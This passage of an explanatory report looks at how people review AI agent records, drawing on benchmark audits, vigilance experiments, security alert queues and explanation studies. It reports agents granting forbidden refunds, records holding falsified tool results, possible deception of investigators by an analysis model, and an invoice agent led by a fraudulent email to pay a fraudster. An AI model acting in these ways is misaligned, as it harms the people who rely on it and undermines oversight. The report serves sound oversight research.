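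More seriously, the checkers apparently started with the first annotator's labels and decided whether to change them. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to accept it, so this procedure probably overstates how often two specialists would agree if each read the record independently.

Zhang and colleagues' method has a similar limitation. The experts discussed each doubtful label until they all agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. The discussion probably removed some careless mistakes, but one confident expert could also have talked the other two into an error. Because the method required them to agree, their final agreement doesn't show how often they were right.

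People who work independently can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Three engineers who read the invoice record separately could all wrongly agree that the Northgate payment was sound.

### Faults that final scores hid

An answer key can spread a mistake in the same way. τ-Bench Airline tests customer-service agents, which must talk to a simulated passenger, look up bookings in a database and follow the airline's written policy. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine were inconsistent with the policy, eight gave the simulated passenger ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Everyone who scored an agent with the faulty key would have got the same wrong results on the affected tasks.

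Kirgis and colleagues looked for faults first in tasks that almost every agent failed, particularly those that gave the more capable agents the most trouble. Language models then read the records and judged whether each answer should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each task themselves. On the original test, 13 models succeeded in all five attempts on an average of 20.8% of the tasks. Excluding the faulty tasks raised the average to 40.0%. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers had looked for faults among the tasks that agents failed. But another team had already found many of the same problems, and agreement between two teams is better evidence than a consensus within one.

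The final scores also did not show differences that would matter to an airline. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated passenger pressed the agent to make an exception to the policy. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy forbade. A language model identified these violations, so the ratio is approximate.

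### How METR read 1,300 records

All these readers could at least open every record, but the specialists described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could not. METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. After a security incident involving about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, three investigators spent six days at the company's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

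Many of the records were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word). At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need roughly 100 hours to read a record of two million tokens. If all 1,300 records were that long, one person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and often directed further agents of their own. The agents looked for patterns and picked out short passages for the investigators to read. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

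In 2025, software was bad at finding errors in these records. The best model in the TRAIL tests correctly identified both the type and location of an error only 11% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues' best method found the decisive step in 14% of runs. Much stronger models have since replaced those, but METR still found its analysis agents unreliable in August 2026. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records.

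The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. In one case, a summary did not make clear that the conduct it described was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it said the first might have overstated the concern.

METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The breadth of the questions may partly explain them, since METR needed to know what had happened and why. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can be good at looking for one specified behaviour in a record even if it is unreliable at longer work.

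The investigators checked samples of the software's work by hand, but passages often made little sense without the surrounding pages. The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators had to take much of the analysis on trust. They say they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of it.

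The investigators were also unsure whether the records were complete and genuine. On the first two visits they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later provided nearly 1,200, including some from the first set, using a simpler and broader search. METR substantially revised its report as more data arrived. At least 7% of the records contained some falsified tool results. The falsifications they found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones might have left no trace.

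To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Parts of many records were missing, however, so the collection contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message system.

An auditor with no technical training could use the same method by picking 100 payments at random from the manufacturer's bank statement and looking for the agent record behind each one. This would reveal missing records but not the Northgate fraud, because that payment has a record and the amounts match.

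## Experiments on novices and experts searching logs for rare events

The specialists who annotated agent records mostly knew that they were reading failed runs. In practice, a reviewer has to find a few bad runs among thousands of good ones, a kind of search that psychologists studied long before AI agents existed. The nearest equivalent to an agent record is a computer network log, which security analysts search for signs of an intrusion. Few experiments have used real analysts. *Cry Wolf* (2020) explains that researchers cannot easily reach analysts because their work is sensitive, and that teaching volunteers to use real monitoring systems is impractical. Much of the evidence therefore comes from students, paid volunteers and people playing a game.

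### Where security knowledge helps

In *Effects of Cyber Security Knowledge on Attack Detection*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) compared people with and without knowledge of network security. Both groups used a simplified intrusion detection system, software that shows an analyst network events that may be part of an attack. Participants judged whether individual events were malicious and whether a sequence of events amounted to an attack.

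People with security knowledge recognized more of the malicious events than novices did and wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless ones. This suggests they were better at telling malicious events from harmless ones, not just using a different threshold for flagging them. They could also distinguish types of attack, which the novices could not.

Security knowledge made less difference when participants judged a whole sequence. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez conclude that accurate detection also requires "situated knowledge" of the particular network. A large file transfer at two in the morning could be a theft on one network and the nightly backup on another, and someone with only general expertise couldn't tell which. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment grouped participants by general knowledge, so they inferred it from where that knowledge fell short.

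For agent records, the result about sequences matters more. In the invoice run, opening an email, updating a supplier and sending a payment are each routine, but the combination is dangerous. A machine-learning specialist reading that record is like a security expert on an unfamiliar network. The accounts-payable supervisor has the situated knowledge, but she may not know how fraudsters work. The experiment suggests that teaching her the common signs of fraud would help her judge single steps, and that an outsider would have a harder time learning what she already knows.

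Reviewing an agent's records is more like an audit manager's job of checking a junior colleague's work papers than a network analyst's job. The manager also judges someone else's finished chain of work, in which a wrong figure on one page spoils the conclusion on another. If the pattern from network security holds in accounting, general training in auditing should help most with checking single entries, while knowledge of the client's business should help more with judging whether the whole file makes sense.

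### Why people miss rare targets

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Psychologists usually demonstrate it with visual search, in which people look through a series of pictures for a particular object. Citing Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, among others, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one picture in ten contains one. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity can't fully explain these rates because both jobs are difficult.

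Rarity therefore lowers the hit rate as well as the share of flags that are right. If the invented firm's reviewers had caught 60% of bad runs in a test where a third of the runs were bad, they would probably catch a smaller percentage at work, where only one run in 500 is bad.

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested for the effect in office work. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job that involved sensitive personal information, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Across the three rates, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, so it drops by about the same amount each time attacks become ten times rarer.

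This is one of the few studies whose participants did work that a compliance officer would recognize, but it was small, with 33 students according to the security company Kaspersky. When 1% of the emails were attacks, each person received only three, so if the groups were equal, the result for the rarest attacks is based on about 33 messages. We also can't safely extend the curve to the invented firm's prevalence of 0.2%, because Sawyer and Hancock didn't test rates that low. Each email was also a separate item, whereas the evidence of a bad run may be spread over many steps.

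Much of the effect seems to arise because people raise their threshold for reporting a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces false alarms as well as hits, which suggests both changes.

A higher threshold is reasonable if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm. At the invented firm, a false flag wastes a few minutes, while the Northgate fraud cost 48,000 dollars, so a reviewer who drifts towards approving everything is adjusting in the wrong direction. Stopping early is probably more harmful with agent records than with pictures, because a record takes minutes to read and the fault may be near the end. A reviewer who had seen hundreds of clean payments might stop at step 7, where the Northgate invoice matches the delivery note, and never reach the change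 of bank account.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which security software blocks more attacks, so users see fewer and become more likely to miss those that get through. Reviewers of agent records should likewise miss a larger share of bad runs if software blocks some before anyone sees them, because the rest become rarer in the queue. The filter described earlier instead makes bad runs more common in the queue, which should improve reviewers' hit rate.

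### Many kinds of fault

Even a filtered queue may contain many kinds of fault, each of them rare. Mitroff and Biggs examined this problem in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using millions of trials from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Thirty of those items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

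Players had nothing at stake. They had also had less practice with the rarest items, so some of that gap may reflect unfamiliarity. A reviewer would have the same disadvantage with a fault she had never seen. If one of the 218 runs in the filtered queue contains an altered bank account, the prevalence of that fault is still below 0.5%, however many of the other runs are bad.

Boredom probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two features at once, one of which appeared more often. They missed the rarer one more often and took longer to respond when they did find it. General inattention, pressing the wrong key or abandoning the search should have affected both features, so people must have been less ready for the rarer one. A reviewer who regularly finds duplicate invoices may therefore overlook a changed account number,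 even when alert and conscientious.

How precisely a reviewer knows what she is looking for also matters. In *How did I miss that?*, a study intended to model errors in radiology, 12 people searched for specific items and for anything in certain broader categories. When the two types of target were equally common, participants missed 9% of the specific ones and 23% of the categorical ones. When only a fifth of the targets were categorical, they missed 5% of the specific ones and 37.5% of the categorical ones. The difference disappeared when categorical targets were four times as common as specific ones.

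Compliance officers should do better when looking for something close to a specific target, such as "a supplier's bank account changed with no phone call on file", than for a category, such as "anything that looks like fraud". Written rules give them many such specific targets. An unfamiliar fraud has to be searched for as a category and is also rare, the combination that produced the worst results in the experiment. But nearly all the responses in the experiment took less than ten seconds, and nobody had to follow a chain of events. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a record can reason about what she sees, which may reduce her misses, though she also has more places to overlook something.

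### Attention over a long watch

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as a person keeps watch for longer. Norman Mackworth studied it after British radar operators in the Second World War began to miss submarines within half an hour. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial and press a button whenever it jumped twice. Correct detections fell by 10% in the first 30 minutes (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023). *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, the 2023 paper that recounts this work, found only three tasks designed to measure the decrement in network security. All three were developed for the US Air Force and were much simpler than an analyst's real work.

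Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, used one of these tasks with 24 volunteers from an air base and the surrounding area. The display listed network addresses, each with a port number that identifies a channel of communication. New entries appeared at the top and pushed the older ones down. When a new entry exactly matched one already in its column, participants had three seconds to press a key. They trained for 15 minutes with spoken feedback, then watched for 40 minutes without it.

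The researchers varied how often the display changed and how many of the changes contained a match. The table shows the percentage of matches that people detected.

| Changes per minute | Changes with a match | Minutes 0–10 | Minutes 10–20 | Minutes 20–30 | Minutes 30–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |
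| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| All participants | | 80% | 81% | 80% | 69% |

Detection held steady for half an hour and then dropped by about 11 percentage points. The individual rows are less reliable, since each represents six people. In the first row, every participant saw four matches in ten minutes, so the fall from 96% to 75% means the group detected 18 of 24 matches instead of 23.

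Pace had a larger effect than time. People detected 89% of the matches on the slow display and 66% on the fast one. Rarity seemed to matter only at the fast pace, where the group with rare matches detected 56% of them and the group with frequent matches detected 77%. At the slow pace, the two groups performed almost identically. This interaction between pace and rarity was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). If it is real, a firm could offset some of the low-prevalence effect by giving reviewers more time for each record.

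Sawyer and colleagues recommend 30-minute shifts for this kind of monitoring. They also point out that an attacker could exploit the effect of rarity by flooding a network with events that trigger the software but are easy for a person to dismiss, which would make the real attack a smaller share of what analysts see. Someone who can email an agent could try the same thing by sending dozens of odd but harmless requests before the fraudulent one.

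Tired watchers may not become worse at recognizing targets. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* explains that a growing reluctance to respond can look like a loss of sensitivity. Participants in the air-base experiment raised false alarms less than 1% of the time, and the researchers did not analyse how that rate changed during the watch, so either explanation fits. The remedy depends on which is right because a reminder to report anything doubtful might help a reluctant watcher but would do little for one who has become worse at recognizing targets.

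Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) found a different pattern in a more realistic test, described in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*. They recruited 25 security analysts and trainees with an average of about six years' experience. For an hour, each participant watched one screen for alarms from decoy files, rated a queue of alerts on another, and looked for unusual totals on a third. Everyone did this twice, once at maximum difficulty throughout and once with the difficulty rising from minimum to maximum.

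At constant difficulty, performance improved over the hour for 24 of the 25 participants, and the published trend implies a gain of about 13 percentage points. When difficulty rose, performance declined for 24 of them, by more than 25 points. Guidetti and colleagues regard the decline as a vigilance decrement, but the alarms also became harder to see and the workload grew, so performance might have fallen even if nobody had tired. The improvement at constant difficulty is more informative because it shows that an hour of demanding and varied work need not reduce a trained person's attention, although practice may have hidden some fatigue.

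Reading finished records differs from both tasks in ways that should favour the reviewer. The record stays on the screen, so she can reread a line or take a break, and she doesn't have to answer within three seconds. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* also questions how far findings from dull laboratory tasks apply in an office. But the reviewer has a much harder judgement to make. The air-base volunteers were looking for one exactly defined target, and their hit and false-alarm rates imply a d′ above 3, far higher than that of people who judged finished agent runs. Approval prompts are more like the watching tasks, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

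### Frequent examples, second readers and feedback

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people detect more rare targets. For that one, the researchers inserted bursts of trials with common targets and feedback into long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. People also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts mainly lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

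Seeded tests could serve the same purpose if the firm grouped some of the planted records together and told reviewers their results immediately afterwards. The extra false alarms would add a lot of work in a full review. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 10%, the invented firm's reviewers would wrongly flag about 500 more runs a week in a full review, but only ten more in the filtered queue. Planted faults may also do little to help reviewers catch other kinds of fault, because people miss whichever target is relatively rare.

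The evidence on second readers conflicts. Wolfe's pairs did no better than single readers, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a later laboratory version of mammogram reading in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets. If two of the firm's reviewers each caught 60% of bad runs independently and the firm acted on a flag from either, they would catch 84%, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to nearly 10%. The real gain would be smaller because both would be reading the same record.

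*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type. Dividing the search this way suits agent records, because spotting different faults takes different knowledge. An accounts supervisor could look only for unusual payments and changes to suppliers, while a systems administrator looked for queries sent to the wrong database. This would take as much labour as having two people read everything, but each would have fewer kinds of fault to keep in mind.

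Letting people correct their last response, another remedy in the same paper, reduced the effect. This helps when someone presses a key too fast and realizes it a moment later, but it would probably help less when a reviewer has spent five minutes on a record and believes her verdict.

Training can make people better at telling threats from harmless events, as well as lower their threshold for flagging one. In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, Dutt, Ahn and colleagues trained people on simulated network alarms, of which either 52% or 12% were real threats, and then tested everyone on a set in which 32% were real. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (2023), the group that had trained on more threats had a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate. This was presumably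 because they had seen more than four times as many threats in the same number of alarms. A week of ordinary agent runs would show reviewers hardly any bad ones, so a firm should be able to teach them more with a collection in which half the runs are bad. However, the test set contained far more threats than a real queue would, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain when only one run in 500 is bad.

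The kind of feedback trainees receive also affects what they learn. In *Training for the unknown*, some trainees received detailed feedback while others saw only numerical summaries of their performance. Detailed feedback sped up learning and improved accuracy. People who saw only summaries failed to learn what certain features of the network events meant or how to combine them into a rule, yet they did better when the test contained a new kind of attack. The proposed explanation is that people search less carefully when a situation looks familiar. A reviewer drilled on changed bank accounts might therefore recognize the Northgate fraud at once, then approve a run in which the agent paid the right account for goods that nobody had ordered. Training reviewers on several kinds of fault, then testing them on a kind they have not practised, would show whether they had learned to examine a record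 or only to recognize familiar faults.

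## Alert queues in security operations and financial compliance

Security analysts and compliance officers search records for rare events every working day, and software can add alerts to their queues faster than they can clear them. A firm would create a similar queue if it used software to flag suspicious agent runs and asked its staff to clear the flags.

A security operations centre watches an organization's computers and network for attacks. It relies on detection rules, each describing something an attacker might do, such as trying hundreds of passwords in a minute. When activity matches a rule, the software raises an alert. Ndichu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which first-line analysts sort the alerts, a second tier investigates those that look serious, and a third looks for attacks the rules may have missed. Most centres also have playbooks, which set out the steps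 for each kind of alert.

Even when first-line analysts escalate a correct alert, the next team may not act on it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the 2013 theft of customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target. New software costing $1.6 million detected the thieves' malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had turned that function off. Many centres do the same because they fear that a false alarm will interrupt the business.

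### What the "99%" means

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one person's estimate. A lead analyst at a British company that monitors other firms' networks told the researchers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," and said staff still had to look at the alarms. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely, with one person putting it at 1 in 100 of those investigated and another at 50 in 200.

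The analysts also disagreed about what counts as a false positive. Some alerts are plainly wrong. One rule looked for "drop table", a command that an attacker can use to delete part of a database, and it fired whenever a certain customer sold a type of furniture with the same name. But the interviewees thought most of the alerts they dismissed were "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may report an outdated version of Java that the machine's owner has decided to keep.

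This distinction may explain an apparent contradiction in the research. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found in interviews that security staff did not regard false positives as a major problem. People who think a tool is doing its job may not call its alerts false, even if they spend all day closing them.

Flags on agent runs would include many benign triggers. If the manufacturer in the invoice example flagged every change to a supplier's bank account, each flag would be correct, but most of the changes would be legitimate. Making the rule better at recognizing account changes wouldn't help the reviewer, who needs to know whether anyone phoned the supplier.

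Security analysts often lack this kind of context. One team investigated a surge of unfamiliar network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. The network team, which sat next to the analysts, didn't know either. Another analyst learned to check customers' working hours after treating a quiet Friday as suspicious when it was the customer's weekend. Analysts who work for outside providers see only the logs and network diagrams that the customer agrees to share.

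### How alert fatigue develops

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them false or trivial. An analyst who has closed the same kind of alert 200 times has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. If the software doesn't show why it raised an alert, she has to find out herself, which makes each one more tiresome. Several interviewees said they had little respect for tools that didn't show their reasons. According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts skim by severity, rely too much on the software's own scores, and suppress whole classes of alert.

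The vigilance decrement sets in during a single watch, but analysts' distrust of a particular rule can last from one shift to the next, so a rest break will not restore their trust. Pressure from managers and customers also affects how analysts handle alerts. Some centres judge staff by how many alerts they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Analysts at outside providers feel the opposite pressure and pass on doubtful alarms to avoid looking incompetent or being fined.

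Analysts can say in interviews that they feel worn down, but interviews don't measure how many attacks they miss as a result. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) came closer to measuring performance in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*. They showed 12 employees of a working security operations centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each was a true security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their answers correctly. The figure is imprecise because only 12 people took part, and it doesn't separate missed attacks from harmless alarms judged to be real. Still, the result suggests that people who know a network can often judge its alarms correctly without being able to explain why.

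If a firm requires a written reason for every approved agent run, an auditor who reads those reasons might conclude that a reviewer was guessing, even though her verdicts were mostly sound.

### Three attacks in 14 million alerts

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted the alerts at one security operations centre. The centre has nine staff and protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, a research facility with more than 17,000 active users. One network monitoring tool raised 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. It averaged about 134,000 alerts a day in the first period of data, which ended in August 2020, and about 25,000 a day in the second, which began in December 2020. By then, the centre had software that automatically blocked some suspicious addresses.

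The researchers worked with two of the centre's analysts to sort the 14.4 million alerts from the second period.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01% is a share of alerts, not of attacks. All 1,114 alerts in the first row came from three attacks, and one of those produced 1,101 of them. Another, in which someone used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency, produced only one of the 24,921 alerts that day. A firm that counts flags on agent runs could be misled in the same way, because one badly broken run might set off hundreds of flags while a careful fraud might set off only one.

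The automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left nearly 14,000 a day. If the nine staff had shared these equally and spent five minutes per alert, each person would have needed about 127 hours a day, so they can't have examined most of these alerts individually.

Many of the benign triggers were hard to identify even afterwards. Some came from scanning programs that other departments had set up without telling the security staff. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and never documented. If a manager changes an agent's task without telling the reviewers, the reviewers will probably waste time on harmless activity in the same way.

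Staff availability also seems to have affected when the centre discovered attacks. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks between eight and ten in the morning or at other times in the working day. In one case, an attacker broke into a server at 3:42 a.m. and the first alert came two minutes later. An analyst recognized the attack at 7:11 and cut the server off. Investigations took much longer than detection, averaging 53 days for the 28 attacks with usable dates.

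Eleven successful attacks are known from the four years. The monitoring tool led staff to seven of them, account owners reported two, and other people or tools uncovered the remaining two. The tool was especially poor at detecting an intruder who logged in with a stolen password and took a few files, because legitimate researchers also log in from all over the world.

The tool detected seven of the eleven known attacks, but its overall detection rate is unknown because the 3.4 million unexplained alerts may include signs of other attacks. Field observation can show how many alerts arrived, how long people took and what they decided. Its main limitation is that it cannot count the attacks that everyone missed. The survey by Alahmadi and colleagues has the same limitation. Five analysts agreed that their tools often missed events, six disagreed and nine were neutral, but none of them could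 have counted the undiscovered attacks. A centre would need seeded tests to estimate that number.

### Adding up weak evidence

*Alert fatigue in security operations centres*, a 2025 review in *ACM Computing Surveys* by Tariq and colleagues, divides the remedies into three groups. Automation reduces or ranks the alerts, augmentation presents them better, and collaboration has people and software work on them together. Risk-based alerting, a form of automation that many centres already use, adds up the evidence about each user or machine and sends it to an analyst only when the total is high. A PDF reader that crashes, a new user account and a large outgoing transfer may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in one day could mean that someone has broken in and is stealing data.

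Some centres that adopted the method have reported large improvements, including a fall in false positives from 78% to 48% of alerts. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested it more systematically on eight sets of alerts. They ranked the alerts by a score based on five signs: the severity of the rule, the number of alerts close together, the variety of those alerts, their rarity, and the irregularity of their timing. To avoid tuning the method to its own test, they chose the weights for each set using only the other seven.

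A randomly chosen true alert outranked a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, averaged across the eight sets. Ranking by severity alone achieved 72%, and chance would give 50%. In one set, from a simulated company network, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. An analyst who read the top 10% would have seen 43 of them, compared with about 29 if she had ranked by severity. In another set, 51 of 1,819 alerts were true, and she would have seen 50 of them instead of about 8.

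An analyst reading the top 10% of the first set would still have had a tedious job, because fewer than 5% of those roughly 919 alerts were true. The experiment involved no analysts, so it shows how well the software ranks alerts but not whether people would find more attacks or tire less. Seven of the eight alert sets came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth came from a real company's servers, but the researchers staged the attack.

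The variety of alerts was the most useful single sign, with an average score of 87%. Rarity did no better than chance overall. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' observation that their three attacks all involved unusually rare combinations of alerts. But three attacks is a small sample, and in some of the sets Uetz and colleagues used, the attack caused a large share of the alerts, so its alerts weren't rare. Firms should at least not assume that the most unusual agent runs are the worst.

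For agent records, the manufacturer could add up evidence by supplier across several runs. An email with new bank details, a change of account, and an unusually large payment would then add to the same total, even if different runs handled them. The software would have to keep the account change on record long enough to catch a fraudster who might wait a month for the next big invoice. Uetz and colleagues warn that attackers could spread out their steps to keep their scores low.

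The best results also relied on alerts that arrived after the one being scored. When the software could use only earlier alerts, the average fell from 92% to 75%. Waiting for later alerts does little harm if someone reviews the runs the next morning, but it matters if the firm wants to stop a payment before it leaves the bank.

### Exclusions that nobody removes

A centre can also reduce its alerts by configuring a rule to ignore certain cases. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied what happens to these exclusions afterwards by examining nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many organizations use. One rule raised an alert on the deletion of important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades to Microsoft's antivirus program kept triggering it, so a maintainer changed the rule to ignore every deletion by a machine account rather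 than a person. This stopped those alerts, but the rule includes no instruction about when to reconsider the exclusion.

In 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 87% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack method. Someone dealing with a noisy rule has a reason to add an exclusion, but removing an old one requires finding out why it is there and whether anything now depends on it.

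An old exclusion isn't necessarily a bad one, and a shared collection of rules may not reflect how individual firms manage their own copies. About 17% of the changes that the researchers' test identified as exclusions were not exclusions. Even so, errors of that size could hardly explain a ratio of more than five to one.

Some exclusions are much easier to exploit than others. Of those that depended on a file's name or location, 64% would have excluded any ordinary program with the right filename, which an attacker can choose. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest first reviewing the broad exclusions that an attacker could easily satisfy.

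The manufacturer could make the same mistake with its agent. Suppose its reviewers are tired of flags on genuine changes of bank details, and someone sets the software to ignore any change whose reason field contains "confirmed by supplier". Most of the flags disappear, including the one on the Northgate payment, because the agent wrote those words in the field itself. A safer exclusion would depend on a record of the phone call in a system that the agent can't edit. The firm could also give every exclusion an owner and an expiry date.

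### Money-laundering alerts and staff messages

Compliance officers at banks work through similar queues. Monitoring software flags customers' transactions that match set scenarios, such as a series of cash deposits each just below the amount the bank must report. An analyst looks at the customer's business and past transactions, then either closes the alert with a written reason or passes it to an investigator. The bank may eventually send a suspicious activity report to the authorities.

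Firms that trade in securities also monitor their employees' emails and chat messages. Some software searches for particular words, and reviewers may read a random sample as well. A search for "guarantee" could find a broker promising a client a profit, but it would also find harmless messages that contain the word.

Both systems naturally flag some benign activity. A restaurant owner who deposits the weekend's takings every Monday may perfectly match a money-laundering scenario. As in network security, the analyst needs to know the customer to tell whether the activity is benign.

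Outcomes are harder to score in financial compliance than in network security. A suspicious activity report records a suspicion, and the bank may never learn whether there was a crime. The share of alerts that lead to reports is therefore a poor measure of accuracy. An analyst who is afraid of missing something can raise that share by reporting doubtful cases, much as the security analysts passed doubtful alarms on to their customers.

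Compliance departments have methods that a firm reviewing agent records could copy. Written typologies describe how particular crimes usually look, so reviewers have specific things to search for. With an escalation route, an analyst knows who will take over a case she can't settle. In quality checks, a second person rereads some of the closed alerts. A firm that has recently begun to use agents may have none of these, and its first reviewer may be a manager who has a list of runs but no written description of what a bad run looks like.

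A quality check on closed alerts can reveal poor judgement, but not the suspicious transactions that no monitoring rule flagged. To find those, a bank has to sample activity that raised no alert, including transactions just below its thresholds.

A bank payment usually comes with little explanation, so the analyst has to look for one. An agent's record includes a fluent, confident explanation at every step, which makes review harder because a tired reviewer can adopt it as her reason for closing the flag.

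But the manufacturer has more control over its agent than a bank has over its customers. It can stop the agent from changing bank details without confirmation, which would also leave its reviewers with fewer flags, whereas a bank can't ask every restaurant to stop depositing cash to reduce alerts. When a reviewer finds a bad run, the manufacturer can also search all the other runs for the same fault, since an agent that trusted one fraudulent email may well have trusted others.

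## User studies of explanations, and how far an agent's own account can be trusted

The Northgate record includes a reason for every step, and a reviewer might hope to use those reasons to tell sound work from faulty work. Designers of "explainable AI" have long hoped that users of other systems could do the same. Their experiments mostly involve software that predicts a price or sorts reviews, but the participants, like a reviewer, see an output and a reason for it, then decide whether to accept it. The main danger is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

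### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 laypeople. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a simple formula that added an amount for each feature, such as floor area or an extra bathroom. Some people saw the whole formula, while others saw only the price it produced. The formula used two features for some people and eight for others. The model's prices were the same across these groups in nearly every case, so any difference in people's estimates came from the presentation.

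People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting what price the model would give, so they understood it. But understanding it didn't help them decide when to follow it. On ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were, their own estimates were no closer to its price than those of people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added 350,000 dollars per bathroom, so its price was far too high. Participants who had the model's help overestimated the price compared with those who had no model, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's error less than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

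Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula had distracted people from the unusual apartment. Their later experiments support this. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those shown it in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

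The formula accurately explained how the model reached its price, but people needed to know that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is a strange thing to price by formula. Similarly, a note at step 9 that Northgate had not changed its bank account in ten years might help a reviewer more than a full and honest explanation of why the agent changed it.

### Reasons that make wrong answers easier to accept

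In many early studies, explanations seemed to help because they persuaded people to follow software that was much more accurate than they were. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the software would have done better alone, so they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer questions from the law school admission test. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the test questions correctly.

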